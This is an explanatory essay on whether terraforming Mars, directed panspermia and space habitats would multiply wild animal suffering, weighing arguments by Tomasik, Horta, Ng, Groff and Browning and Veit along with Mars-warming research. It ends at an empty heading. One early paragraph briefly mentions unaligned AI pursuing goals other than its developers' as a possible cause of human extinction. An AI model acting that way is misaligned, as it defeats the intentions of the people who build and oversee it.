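# Spreading Wild Animal Suffering Through Space Settlement and Terraforming

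## What is the worry about spreading wild animals beyond Earth?

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live outside human care, from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predation. As far as anyone knows, it happens only on Earth. If humanity spreads into space, it may take animals along or seed lifeless planets with microbes from which animals later evolve. Some philosophers and animal advocates fear that either course would multiply the suffering and early death common in nature, perhaps enormously.

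Some centuries from now, settlers might thicken the air of a cold, dry planet and warm it until water runs on the surface. They could introduce microbes first, then plants, and then animals, such as trout in the rivers, flies and beetles in the new meadows, and bullfrogs in the ponds. The animals would take hold with nobody looking after them. The worry is about what life would be like for one of those frogs, even if the planet looked like a triumph from orbit.

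Most wild animals live very short lives. A female bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season, according to *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009), an essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering. Nearly every later discussion of the subject mentions it. Once the ponds are full, the number of frogs holds roughly steady, so on average each parent leaves one offspring that survives to replace it. The others die as eggs, tadpoles or small frogs, because they are eaten, starve, dry out or fall sick. Perhaps one egg in several thousand becomes an old bullfrog. Trout lay 200 to 6,000 eggs, and most of their young also die early. An adult horn fly lives two to four weeks.

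Whether any of this is bad for the animals depends on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. An egg that a fish swallows an hour after it is laid presumably feels nothing, but a tadpole or a beetle may. In 2024 a group of biologists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which, according to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024), affirms "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. That covers every animal on the imagined planet. Kristin Andrews, in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, stresses that the signatories do not say insects are obviously conscious, only that the chance is real enough to call for research and precaution. Some scientists think even this goes too far, and a critic writing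 in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, calls the declaration a "broad overstatement". Even a conscious animal might not be sentient, since it could in principle have experiences, such as of light and dark, that feel neither good nor bad.

If the tadpoles do feel something, the next question is whether their net welfare, the good in their lives minus the bad, is positive or negative. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 tadpoles from one clutch live long enough to become sentient, and two of them grow up. Suppose also that the other 998 have lives of neutral value until they die, and that each of their deaths counts as one unit of bad. The two survivors would then need 499 units of good each to bring the clutch's net welfare up to zero. If only ten tadpoles became sentient and two of them grew up, the survivors would need four units each. The result therefore depends heavily on when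 young animals begin to feel, and on how bad a quick death is compared with the good in a long life.

The settlers in this story practised terraforming, which means changing a planet's air, temperature and chemistry until Earth-like life can live on it. Animals could also come to live beyond Earth in other ways. One is directed panspermia, which Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, defines as deliberately sending microorganisms to a lifeless planet to seed it with life. If animals evolved there, they would do so long after the senders had gone, and nobody would have chosen them. People might also build space habitats, large enclosed structures in which they live, perhaps with animals for company. A lake and a wood inside such a structure could bring in the same insects and frogs, in smaller numbers and with keepers nearby.

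Artificial intelligence matters here because it may determine who makes these choices. Aligned AI does what its human developers or users intend, while unaligned AI pursues other goals. Sivula lists unaligned AI, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war, among the things that could destroy humanity before it sends life beyond Earth. Aligned AI might instead provide the engineering that settlers need. But it would not necessarily protect wild animals, because the people whose intentions it follows may have no intentions about them.

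### The argument in steps

The worry can take the form of a short argument:

1. Many animals in the wild have lives that go badly for them.
2. A civilization that survives and spreads into space may create many more such lives.
3. Adding such lives makes the world worse.
4. So humanity's survival carries a cost, and people who weigh up the value of survival usually leave it out.

Step 1 is mainly empirical. Biologists can count eggs, time deaths and measure stress hormones. But the step also requires a moral judgment about how much pleasure makes up for how much pain. *The unproven and unprovable case for net wild animal suffering*, a reply to Tomasik on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how many hours of grazing would balance five minutes in a predator's jaws. It grants that wild animals suffer but doubts that anyone can show their lives to be good or bad overall. If that is right, fieldwork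 alone cannot settle step 1.

Step 2 is a prediction, partly about engineering and partly about what future people will want. Settlers might never bother with animals, or might stock their planet only with animals they had made comfortable. Evolution on a seeded world might also go differently than it did on Earth. Sivula grants that the amount of suffering on Earth could be an unfortunate anomaly, but adds that its occurrence here suggests it could happen elsewhere. Step 2 is only a claim about what "may" happen, which is enough for the argument if one is willing to multiply a chance by what is at stake. A one-in-ten chance of creating a thousand biospheres like Earth's (a biosphere is all the living things on a world and the environment that sustains them) amounts to a hundred such biospheres in expectation. People who distrust that kind of multiplication will find the argument weaker.

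Step 3 is a moral claim, and no observation could confirm or refute it. It seems easy to judge for a single creature, because hardly anyone would defend creating an animal whose whole life was agony. A planet is a harder case because some of its lives go well, so judging it requires a view about how the good and bad lives add up.

The argument therefore comes in two versions that rely on different steps. Most writers make a strong claim at step 1, that suffering outweighs happiness in nature as a whole, and then need little more than the ethical premise that it is bad to create more suffering than happiness. An unsigned 2025 draft, *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, makes only the modest claim that very large numbers of wild animals suffer severe harm. Its stronger claim comes at step 3, that anyone who brings new beings into existence should have to meet a higher standard than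 a small expected surplus of pleasure. This version doesn't depend on knowing the balance of pleasure and pain. Its weak point is the standard, since one strict enough to rule out populating a planet with wild animals might also rule out having children in hard times.

The conclusion in step 4 is only that there is a downside, and other considerations could outweigh it. Someone could accept all four steps and still be glad if humanity survived the arrival of advanced AI, because human lives are good or because later generations might help animals. If humans vanished, Earth's wild animals would go on living and dying, and nobody would be left who could help them.

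### Where the worry came from

Concern about cruelty in nature is old. Tomasik quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the nineteenth century that nature does every day what people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another. In July 2009, Tomasik extended this concern mostly by considering its scale, first the number of animals and then how large the future could be.

Tomasik's 2009 essay argues that wild animals vastly outnumber those on farms, in laboratories and in homes, so that people who care about animals should care about wild ones too. It goes on to claim that suffering probably outweighs happiness among them, and it offers two reasons. One is personal. Tomasik would give up several years of his own life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild, so he doubts that an animal with only a year or two to live comes out ahead. That tells a reader something about Tomasik and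 rather little about minnows, and he admits that the belief is controversial. His other reason carries more weight. Most of the happiness and suffering one should expect to find in nature belongs to small animals, and nearly all of these die within days or weeks of hatching. He concedes that insects may feel nothing. Still, he puts their number at about 10<sup>18</sup>, a billion billion, and even a small chance of suffering multiplied by a figure like that is large. (He also notes that the product shrinks if the intensity of feeling depends on the amount of nervous tissue, as it may.)

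Tomasik thinks that ecology is too complicated for quick fixes and that the most useful thing to do now is to get more people to care about wild animal suffering, because future people will have far more power over nature than we do. He fears that they may take up terraforming, directed panspermia or simulations containing sentient creatures "without giving much thought to the consequences for wild animals". He discusses these technologies in only one paragraph near the end of a long essay, but in the opening summary he calls it the "#1 priority" to make sure that future intelligence prevents wild animal suffering rather than multiplying it.

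Five years later, Tomasik devoted an essay to the idea, *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014). The essay is patchy, and he salvaged it from a conference paper he never finished. Tomasik ranks the ways new wildlife might arise by how likely they seem, calling the terraforming of Mars "fairly realistic" and directed panspermia more speculative. Believers have long asked why a good God would create a world with so much cruelty. Tomasik says people who make new ecosystems should ask themselves the same question and pause to look for kinder alternatives.

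In the 2014 essay, Tomasik also questions his own main examples. He finds it unlikely that a civilization could seed distant planets with microbes without also sending out self-replicating spacecraft, and he expects most minds in the long run to be digital. Simulated animals may therefore concern him more than animals on terraformed planets. Our descendants might recreate Earth's old forests in a computer out of nostalgia, game designers might fill their worlds with monsters, and biologists might rerun evolution to see what happens. He argues that the creatures in these programs would suffer when eaten if their brains were as detailed as real ones.

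In the 2016 version of the essay, Tomasik complained that people who propose such projects "almost always" ignore the animals' feelings. The 2018 version omits this sentence, which had become slightly less true by then. Tomasik (2015) had revised the 2009 essay and published it under its old title in the journal *Relations*, with a separate section on spreading suffering to new places, and a few writers on the risks of space settlement soon mentioned the point.

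Academic philosophers took up the worry in earnest from 2021, when the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published Gary O'Brien's *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022) online. The paper argues that a seeding mission would probably do more harm than good. Sivula (2022) was more hesitant and advised humanity to wait until research settles some of the empirical questions. *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, by the futurist Anders Sandberg, reports that he and the ethicist Asher Soryl also favoured waiting, although they lean towards opposite moral views.

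### How four moral views judge the planet

The opposite views are biocentrism and welfarism, and they disagree about what has value in the first place.

Biocentrism is the view that living things have value in themselves, whether or not they are sentient. A biocentrist would consider the planet of trout, beetles and bullfrogs much better than bare rock, and would count even the moss and the bacteria in the mud as part of the gain. Sandberg says that for a biocentrist, seeding dead worlds is a moral obligation. Sivula separates a strong form of the view, on which every living thing has value, from weaker forms that reserve value for complex or sentient life. On the weaker forms, the frogs would still have value but the bacteria would not. A biocentrist can regret the tadpoles' deaths and still think they don't cancel the value of the animals and plants that live.

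Welfarism is the view that the only thing that matters in itself is how well lives go for those who live them. A welfarist can't judge the planet without knowing what life is like for the animals there, such as trout and beetles. The settlers have done good if net welfare is positive, but if it is negative, they have done harm on a planetary scale, and in Sandberg's words it would have been better to let the planet "remain a dead rock".

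That leaves open how to weigh the good against the bad. Classical utilitarianism, the best-known welfarist theory, gives happiness and suffering equal weight and says to maximize happiness minus suffering. If the planet would hold 110 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, a classical utilitarian would support the project and favor repeating it on a second planet. With 90 units of happiness instead, they would oppose it. Of the four views, this one is the most sensitive to new evidence, because a modest change in what biologists believe about tadpoles could reverse its conclusion.

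Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most of these views hold that other things matter too, so people who hold them may disagree about the bullfrog planet. The paper describes a traveller who can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to another planet and help a thousand beings who live in misery. Many people would help the thousand first, which suggests that they see no great urgency in filling an empty world, even with happy creatures. The bullfrog planet is a worse option than the empty one because its happy lives come with miserable ones that nobody needed to create. Someone with a suffering-focused view would probably reject it even at 110 to 100. Some people go further and think that no amount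 of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. If even a few of the deaths in the ponds are that bad, they would reject the planet no matter how many frogs live to old age.

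## Does suffering outweigh happiness in the wild?

The usual argument that suffering outweighs happiness in the wild begins with reproduction. Most species, like the bullfrog, have far more young than can survive. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reprints some typical numbers in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995): a starling lays four to six eggs in a clutch, an American lobster about 8,500, and an eastern oyster at least half a million. Biologists traditionally call the strategy of having many young and investing little in each r-selection. Humans, who have few children and look after them for years, are near the other extreme, K-selection.

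Suppose a frog lays 10,000 eggs in her life and, because the population is stable, two of the young survive. If a tenth of the other 9,998 become sentient before they die, and each of those deaths involves one unit of suffering, the total is about 1,000 units. Each survivor would need about 500 units of happiness to balance this.

How much happiness 500 units represents depends on how long a death takes. If a tadpole dies in ten seconds, 500 units come to 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, of happiness as intense as the pain. A frog that lives for several years might well experience that much. If the tadpole starves for a day, each survivor needs 500 days of such happiness. Happiness may also be much milder than the pain of dying, in which case survivors need it for longer.

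| Share of the doomed young that become sentient | Time each one spends dying | Happiness each survivor needs, if it is as intense as the pain | The same, if happiness is a hundredth as intense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| 10% | 10 seconds | 83 minutes | 6 days |
| 10% | 1 hour | 21 days | 6 years |
| 10% | 1 day | 500 days | 137 years |
| 100% | 1 day | 14 years | 1,370 years |

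Every row of the table uses the same number of eggs, which is the figure that makes the argument striking and the only one anybody has counted. The share of eggs that become sentient animals, the time they take to die, and the relative strength of pleasure and pain are all guesses. Because these guesses are multiplied together, modest changes in each can move the amount of happiness needed to offset the suffering from an afternoon to several lifetimes. The table also leaves out any happiness the tadpoles have before they die, which would lower that amount, and any misery in the adults' lives, which would raise it.

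### Horta's cod

The philosopher Oscar Horta estimated the suffering of Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine in a 2010 paper against what he calls the idyllic view of nature. Gregory Mikkelson's *Convergence and Divergence Between Ecocentrism and Sentientism Concerning Net Value* (2018) sets out Horta's figures. The gulf holds about a million adult cod, and each lays about a million eggs a year. Horta guesses that a tenth of the eggs hatch, puts the chance that the hatchlings are sentient at one in ten, and assumes ten seconds of suffering for each one that a predator eats. This gives 100 billion seconds, or about 3,200 years, of expected suffering each year. In a later paper, Horta concluded that suffering "vastly outweighs well-being in nature".

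Mikkelson objects that Horta counted only the suffering. The 100 billion seconds of suffering, divided among a million adults, come to 100,000 seconds each, or a little over a day. An adult cod that gets slightly more than a day's worth of well-being out of a whole year therefore makes up for the suffering of all its lost offspring. Mikkelson adds that a young cod may enjoy more than ten seconds of life before a predator catches it, and that the predator benefits from the meal.

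His reply is fair given Horta's numbers, but it assumes that a second of contentment offsets a second of being eaten. If being eaten is a hundred times as intense as a cod's ordinary contentment, the adult needs 116 contented days a year, which is still possible. If it is a thousand times as intense, the adult needs more than three years of contentment per year, which is impossible. It is also doubtful that the predators' enjoyment adds to the total happiness, because many of them are fish with surplus young of their own, and anyone who counts the enjoyment of their meals should also count the deaths of their larvae.

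In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit (2023) extend the cod example to whole lifetimes. They start from two million eggs, of which two survive, and keep Horta's other guesses, so the young suffer for a total of 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. Browning and Veit rate this suffering at the maximum intensity, 100 on a scale of 100, and suppose that the two survivors each live for 16 years at a barely positive 0.1. Pleasure still outweighs suffering, by more than eight to one according to Browning and Veit, though their own figures give about five to one. They argue more broadly that even if most wild animals have bad lives, it does not follow that suffering prevails in the wild, because the few good lives may last so much longer than the many bad ones.

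The logic is sound, and writers on the other side do sometimes treat the first claim as if it established the second. But the result for cod depends heavily on its assumptions, including the 0.1, which nobody has measured. If each death takes a minute instead of ten seconds, suffering slightly outweighs happiness. If each adult lays a million eggs every year, as in Horta's version, instead of a million over a lifetime, suffering outweighs happiness by about three to one.

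Mikkelson gives a similar answer about wolves. Horta had argued against returning predators to the wild, citing studies of Yellowstone National Park in which elk died more often, showed more stress and ate worse after wolves came back in 1995. Mikkelson replies that fewer elk meant more willows and aspens, which led to more beavers, songbirds, fish and amphibians. But having more animals is better for animals only if their lives are good on balance, which is the point in dispute. Mikkelson also argues that living conditions improved, which would help his case more, but he offers no measurement of how the animals felt.

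### An economist's proof and its mistake

Ng hoped that evolutionary theory could replace some of this guesswork. He argued informally that an animal that starves or is killed by a predator before it can mate has missed most of life's pleasures and probably had a bad life overall. He also made a mathematical argument about how much enjoyment and suffering natural selection would produce.

In Ng's model, pleasure and pain are incentives, and both use up energy and tissue. An animal's incentive to succeed is the gap between how success feels and how failure feels. Natural selection could create that gap with pleasure alone, by making success very pleasant and failure neutral. Ng thinks this would be wasteful, because each extra unit of feeling takes more resources than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of a feeling is the square root of the resources used to produce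 it. Two units of pleasure then take four units of resources. One unit of pleasure for success and one unit of pain for failure create the same gap, and they take only one unit of resources each.

Now let *n* animals fail for every one that succeeds. Selection spends *a* on the pleasure of each success and *b* on the pain of each failure, and the same function *f* turns both into feeling. Selection makes the incentive, *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), as large as possible while the total cost, *a* + *nb*, stays fixed. The cost of pain carries the weight *n* because animals pay only for the feelings they actually have, and *n* times as many of them fail. The best split satisfies

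*f*′(*b*) = *n* *f*′(*a*),

where *f*′ is the slope of the function, or the extra feeling that one more unit of resources buys. With diminishing returns the slope falls as spending rises, so *b* has to be smaller than *a*. Put less formally, where failure is common, each failure hurts less. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species.

Total suffering exceeds total happiness if these smaller pains, multiplied by *n*, exceed the pleasure of the one success, so that *n* *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*). Ng judged from a diagram that this holds whenever failures outnumber successes, and he called the result the Buddhist Premise.

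The diagram misled him. Zach Groff, then at Stanford University, found the error and wrote the correction together with Ng himself. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, start from the condition above, which means that *n* equals *f*′(*b*) divided by *f*′(*a*). Substituting that into the inequality turns it into

*f*(*b*) *f*′(*b*) > *f*(*a*) *f*′(*a*).

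Each side of the inequality is half the slope of the *square* of *f*. Since *b* is smaller than *a*, the inequality must hold if the squared function also has diminishing returns. That condition is stricter than the one Ng had assumed, and many reasonable functions don't meet it. In Groff and Ng's counterexample, *f* is resources raised to the power of three quarters. The table compares it with two other powers that also have diminishing returns, using ten failures for each success.

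| Feeling equals resources to the power of | Pleasure of one success, relative to the pain of one failure | Overall balance |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1,000 times | Enjoyment is 100 times suffering |
| 1/2 | 10 times | Equal |
| 1/4 | 2.2 times | Suffering is 4.6 times enjoyment |

Groff and Ng suspect that the true function may be logarithmic, because perception often works that way. For example, people can see that an 11-centimetre line is longer than a 10-centimetre one, but they can't tell 101 centimetres from 100. With a logarithmic function, whether enjoyment or suffering is greater can depend on the resources available per animal. If *f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) and there are nine failures for each success, one unit of resources per animal gives 2.3 for enjoyment and 0.9 for suffering, while three units give 3.0 for enjoyment and 7.2 for suffering. Groff and Ng tentatively suggest that more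 resources per animal might correspond to more intense experience, which would make the balance worse for animals that feel more.

The correction removed a proof of net suffering but did not prove the opposite. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, a post from when the correction came out, Groff stressed that suffering may still predominate, and he worried that many people had got their pessimism from the incorrect result. Academic papers had cited Ng, and other papers had cited those. Tomasik replied that he had always considered the model at most an "extremely weak argument", and Groff agreed that this kind of reasoning deserves little weight.

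About 5,000 of a frog's offspring die for each one that survives. With the three-quarters power, the pleasure of one surviving frog would have to be about 125 billion times the pain of one lost tadpole. That ratio is not believable. The model is useful for showing that a large number of deaths does not by itself prove net suffering, but I would not draw any further conclusion from it.

Some readers drew a more hopeful conclusion from the correction, that natural selection will have reduced any suffering an animal can hardly avoid. Lukas Gloor disputes this in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026). He grants that it may be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little reason to protect a leg, but argues that sea turtles are different. Most hatchlings die young, but the survivors need their flippers for fifty years or more, and every turtle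 alive descends from survivors. Turtles therefore inherit a sense of pain that helps survivors protect their bodies, and hatchlings feel that pain too when a gull catches them.

Gloor adds that hunger and fear work differently from the pain of an injury. Hunger has to keep an animal looking for food, so it can't fade just because it is common. An internal parasite may cause pain for months although the host can do nothing about it, and old animals get arthritis after natural selection has largely stopped acting on them. He sees no equally common accident that causes months of bliss, since an animal in that state would probably neglect to eat. Gloor admits that these are armchair arguments too, but they are reason enough not to assume that common suffering must be mild.

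### How bad are the deaths, and the days before them?

Browning and Veit think deaths in the wild are often less terrible than they look. Most predators kill quickly, because prey that stays alive may get away. Shock may also dull the pain. The explorer David Livingstone described being in a lion's jaws as "dreamy" and noticed his injuries only after he escaped. Laboratory rats become less sensitive to pain when they meet a cat. A drug that blocks opioids reverses this effect, which suggests that fear releases the body's own painkillers.

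This is decent evidence about the moment of attack, but weaker evidence about slower deaths. Tomasik describes a zebra that takes five or six minutes to suffocate under a lioness, and birds with salmonella that shiver and stagger for one to three days. He argues that once death is certain, natural selection doesn't favor making it bearable. Browning and Veit answer that a shock response that helps some animals escape would also ease the deaths of some that don't. They accept that starvation and disease can last for days or weeks, but reply that this is still short compared with most animals' lives. It is not short compared with the life of a tadpole that dies a week after hatching. For such brief lives, they argue that a few bad days add little to total suffering, but whether that is true depends on how many such animals there are.

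Fear might spoil the rest of an animal's life even if death is quick. Tomasik cites experiments in which mice that had spent five minutes exposed to a cat still did worse on memory tests more than two weeks later. Browning and Veit point out that captive animals in such studies can't escape the predator. A wild elk that avoids open meadows may be cautious without being frightened, much as a person can lock the front door calmly. Chronic stress also weakens the immune system, so Browning and Veit expect natural selection to have limited it.

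Browning and Veit mainly object that pessimists rarely list the pleasures of wild animals. A hungry animal suffers but then enjoys eating, and a warm den is a comfort after the cold. Young animals play, and there is some evidence that birds enjoy singing for its own sake. Browning and Veit even suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good, because an animal that enjoys existing will try harder to stay alive. Gloor, by contrast, thinks an animal's background mood will more often be negative, because there are many more ways for a body to be too cold, too dry, too hungry or too exposed than for everything to be right.

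This disagreement matters more than the one about predators. If a surviving frog feels mildly good for most of several years, that could outweigh the suffering in the first three rows of the frog table. If she feels mildly bad, the adults add to the suffering, and the number of eggs hardly matters. Both sides argue from what would have been useful to an ancestor, and either argument is easy to make. Existing research doesn't help much, because it is lopsided. A report from the research organization Rethink Priorities quotes a review that found a bias in animal welfare science "toward the study of negative experiences".

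### When do young animals begin to feel?

The answer probably varies greatly between species. Tomasik relies on a 2005 review by the European Food Safety Authority, according to which most fish and amphibians hatch poorly developed and then develop rapidly. Octopuses, squid, and the fish and amphibians that hatch well developed may have the potential for awareness some time before hatching. On that evidence, many frogs die before they can feel anything, but a tadpole that has been swimming for some weeks is more likely to be able to feel.

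Browning and Veit add an evolutionary reason to doubt that newly hatched animals can suffer. A brain that can suffer uses a lot of energy, and it helps only if the animal can act on what it feels. If fish eat hatchlings at random, early sentience brings little benefit. This conflicts with Gloor's point about turtles. Which view is right may depend on how much the animal's body changes as it grows. A baby turtle is already built like an adult, so it would be odd if it began to feel pain only years after hatching. A tadpole or a maggot rebuilds much of its body before adulthood, which makes it more plausible that sentience develops late.

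Whether adult frogs are sentient is a separate question. Ng writes that a frog's brain responds to small moving objects, so a frog may starve while surrounded by motionless insects. This looks mechanical, but Ng warns against concluding too much from it, since humans also do many things automatically. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* cites recent reviews that find sentience in fishes and many invertebrates more probable than people commonly believe.

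Such findings raise the expected happiness in the wild as well as the expected suffering. If there is a 50% chance that frogs feel anything at any age, the expected suffering of the tadpoles and the expected happiness of the adults are both half what they would be if frogs certainly could feel, and the break-even point stays the same. The balance shifts with the probability that the young can feel given that the adults can. Horta's one-in-ten figure applies to hatchlings, and the balance depends heavily on it.

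### Can pleasure make up for pain?

The calculations so far assume that pleasure and pain can be weighed on one scale, which some philosophers deny. Browning and Veit discuss Christopher Belshaw's argument that animals lack the psychological continuity needed for a good month to make up for an hour of agony. They side with Tatjana Višak, who replies that pleasure can compensate an animal for suffering just as it can compensate a person. Stevan Harnad objects to offsetting one individual's suffering with another's pleasure, and says that his own orgasms cannot make up for somebody else's agony. Ng responded that even mild reforms, such as larger cages for chickens, rely on comparing one creature's welfare with another's. He has a point, since larger cages require weighing a farmer's loss against a hen's gain. Still, one can compare a small loss with a large relief without believing that enough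 pleasure for one creature would justify torment for another.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* concludes that "more pleasure than suffering" is too vague to test. Two people could agree about every fact of a fish's life and still disagree about whether her meals make up for the deaths of her siblings. Tomasik acknowledges that his own view depends on this kind of value judgment. He thinks other creatures' pleasure cannot outweigh unbearable suffering, so for him it will "always remain obvious" that suffering dominates in nature, whatever researchers discover about cod.

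### What have researchers measured?

Researchers have measured parts of the problem, such as death rates, hormone levels, body condition and behaviour. But no writer in this debate can point to a measurement of net welfare across a whole wild population, including the young that die early. Wild Animal Initiative funds and carries out research on the subject, and its *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) describes the organization as still developing "baseline knowledge about what wild animals' lives are like".

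Stress hormones alone can't show how an animal feels, because an elk's may rise when it is afraid or when it has been running. Wild Animal Initiative therefore wants researchers to validate each welfare marker before relying on it. They would choose a range of conditions, predict which ones should feel good or bad to the animal, and check whether the marker changes as predicted. Researchers have done little of this so far. Even if they had a well-tested marker for adult elk, they could not use it to judge how newly hatched fish feel, and the reproduction argument depends on animals like those.

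### Would a new biosphere repeat the pattern?

Animals that settlers bring from Earth would keep much of the same pattern. A transplanted bullfrog lays as many eggs as it did on Earth, and its tadpoles have the same nerves. Leaving out predators would change how the surplus tadpoles die, but not how many die. In a pond without fish, they would starve or die of disease, which is probably slower. Only a lower birth rate or human intervention could change this pattern.

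The first generations on an empty planet might do better, because more of their young would survive. If 20 of the frog's offspring live instead of two, each needs only about 50 units of happiness to offset the suffering of the rest. But a population that grows tenfold every generation soon fills any planet, so this advantage would not last. Growth also doesn't guarantee that happiness outweighs suffering. In an example of Ng's, each adult has ten offspring, of which three survive with two units of welfare each and seven die with minus one each. The offspring of each adult have a total welfare of minus one, so net suffering triples with the population every generation.

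New surroundings could also make life harder. Michael St Jules argues in *Changes in conditions are a priori bad for average animal welfare* that animals are adapted to the conditions their ancestors evolved in, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt them than help. Moving to another planet would be a very large change, with different gravity and seasons and perhaps different competitors. But settlers would not choose the conditions at random. They might pick species that suit the place and leave some parasites behind, so the argument is only a weak reason to expect worse lives than on Earth.

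Life that evolves from microbes is much harder to predict, and it might never produce animals. Sivula notes that complex life may be very unlikely to emerge even where simple life is common, and a planet of bacteria would presumably contain no suffering. The senders could try to give evolution a head start, which would make animals more likely.

If complex life evolves, Gary O'Brien expects natural selection to favour scarcity and antagonism, as it has on Earth. His claim about scarcity is persuasive. Anything that copies itself, on any planet and with any chemistry, will multiply until it runs short of food or space, or until something eats it. Conflict over what is left seems nearly as likely, though organisms also cooperate. But neither scarcity nor conflict is itself suffering. Trees compete for light and bacteria poison one another, presumably without feeling anything. Scarcity also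 doesn't determine how many offspring die young. On Earth it has produced both box turtles, which lay two to seven eggs at a time, and oysters, which lay a million.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that natural selection favours pain. Pain steers animals away from injury, illness and predators, and there is some evidence that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward. The draft adds that animals find missing a reward frustrating but get little enjoyment from avoiding a punishment, which would further increase suffering relative to happiness. Browning and Veit would dispute this last point, since they count relief and comfort among the most common pleasures.

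Pain seems like something that could evolve more than once, but it is useful only to a creature that can choose what to do. Ng argues that feelings are worth the resources they use when an animal faces situations too varied for fixed responses, so animals in a world of simple habitats might get by on reflexes. His reasoning about resources also applies to pleasure as much as to pain. If motivating animals with both takes the fewest resources, an evolved biosphere should contain both, and we can't tell which would be greater from the argument that pain would evolve.

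Another objection is that all of this generalizes from one planet, which may be an anomaly. The draft replies that, with no other example, there is no reason to expect a new biosphere to be any less harsh. Earth also provides slightly more evidence than "one planet" suggests. Octopuses and mammals evolved large brains on separate branches of the animal family tree, so if both can feel pain, complex feeling may have evolved here at least twice. They do share distant ancestors and the same basic chemistry, but so would any life that grew from Earth's microbes. But only a planet that produced minds could have observers to study it, so we may overestimate how often minds arise if we judge from Earth.

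If Earth is the guide, someone who believes that suffering outweighs happiness among wild animals here should expect the same on a seeded planet where animals evolve, while someone persuaded by Browning and Veit should expect the animals there to have lives that are good on balance.

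## How could Earth-like life be spread to other worlds?

Space habitats, terraforming and directed panspermia could lead to animals living beyond Earth on very different timescales. Animals could arrive in a space habitat, or under a dome on Mars, as soon as people start growing plants there. On the open surface of Mars, they would need oxygen, which might take a thousand years or more to build up. On a distant planet seeded with microbes, animals would have to evolve, which took about three billion years on Earth.

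### Warming Mars

Mars has an average temperature of about −63°C. Its air is 95% carbon dioxide and has a pressure of about 6 millibars, compared with about 1,000 at sea level on Earth. An older idea for terraforming the planet was to release carbon dioxide from the ice caps, soil and rocks to thicken the atmosphere so it would trap more heat.

*Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars* (Jakosky and Edwards, 2018) estimates how much carbon dioxide is left on Mars and concludes that there is too little to terraform the planet. Most of the early atmosphere has escaped to space. Releasing all the frozen carbon dioxide at the poles would raise the pressure to 15 millibars at most. Soil grains may hold another 40 millibars' worth, but releasing it would require heating the ground across the whole planet to a depth of 100 metres, and warmth from the surface would take about 10,000 years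 to reach that depth. Strip-mining carbonate rocks and heating them to 300°C might yield 12 millibars. The paper takes 20 millibars as the realistic maximum, which would warm Mars by less than 10°C. Stable liquid water needs about 60°C of warming, which would take about 1,000 millibars of carbon dioxide.

In *Mars as a Planet B?* (2025), Forget, Barthomeuf and colleagues also write that after thirty years of Mars exploration, the feasibility of restoring the planet's early carbon dioxide atmosphere is "strongly questioned". Without thicker air, people would need more than an oxygen mask to go outdoors.

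Newer proposals leave the air thin at first and use artificial dust to warm the planet. Mars loses most of its heat as infrared light at wavelengths that carbon dioxide does not absorb. Ansari, Kite and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles*, designed metal rods nine thousandths of a millimetre long, a little smaller than glitter, that block this heat but let sunlight through to the ground. In two climate models, releasing 30 litres of rods a second warmed the planet by about 30°C or more. Weight for weight, the rods were over 5,000 times as effective as the best greenhouse gases. The average temperature would still be −30°C, but ice near the surface could melt in summer over large areas, and microbes could begin to grow there.

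The calculation assumed that each rod stays in the air for ten years, but nobody knows whether it would. Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues (2026), in *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars*, call particle lifetime the biggest uncertainty. They now assume a lifetime of one year, with 60 litres of particles released each second to warm Mars by 35°C. They think the method needs a lifetime of at least four months, while dust storms on Mars clear in about three. The particles might also clump together and fall, and in the worst case the clumps could cool the planet. So far, researchers have made small test batches of magnesium particles and confirmed that they absorb infrared light as predicted.

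Warming Mars by 35°C would be expensive, but not absurdly so. Estimates by Kite and colleagues imply a cost of $14 billion to $46 billion a year if the price of landing a kilogram on Mars falls from about $100,000 to $2,000. The researchers warn that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

Mirrors in orbit could also warm Mars by adding sunlight, but only in small areas. Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Terraforming Mars* that warming the whole planet this way would take 10 million to 100 million square kilometres of mirror, while the planet's surface is only 144 million square kilometres. Insulating sheets laid on the ground could also warm small areas. Three centimetres of aerogel, a very light solid, can raise the temperature beneath it by more than 60°C.

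Warmth from particles would last only as long as the factories kept running. Kite and colleagues assume no tipping point after which Mars would stay warm by itself, and its temperature responds to a change in heating in less than a year. If production stopped and the particles settled in a year or two, a frog pond on Mars would freeze soon afterwards. *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming* (2026) notes that earlier three-dimensional models either fixed the particle layer in place or assumed constant release, so they reveal little about such a failure. In Nautilus' *The Thorny Ethics of Making Alien Planets Habitable* (2024), the astronomer Erika Nesvold cites a definition of terraforming that a Mars warmed by particles would not meet, because it requires the new environment to sustain itself with little or no further technology.

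### From microbes to animals on Mars

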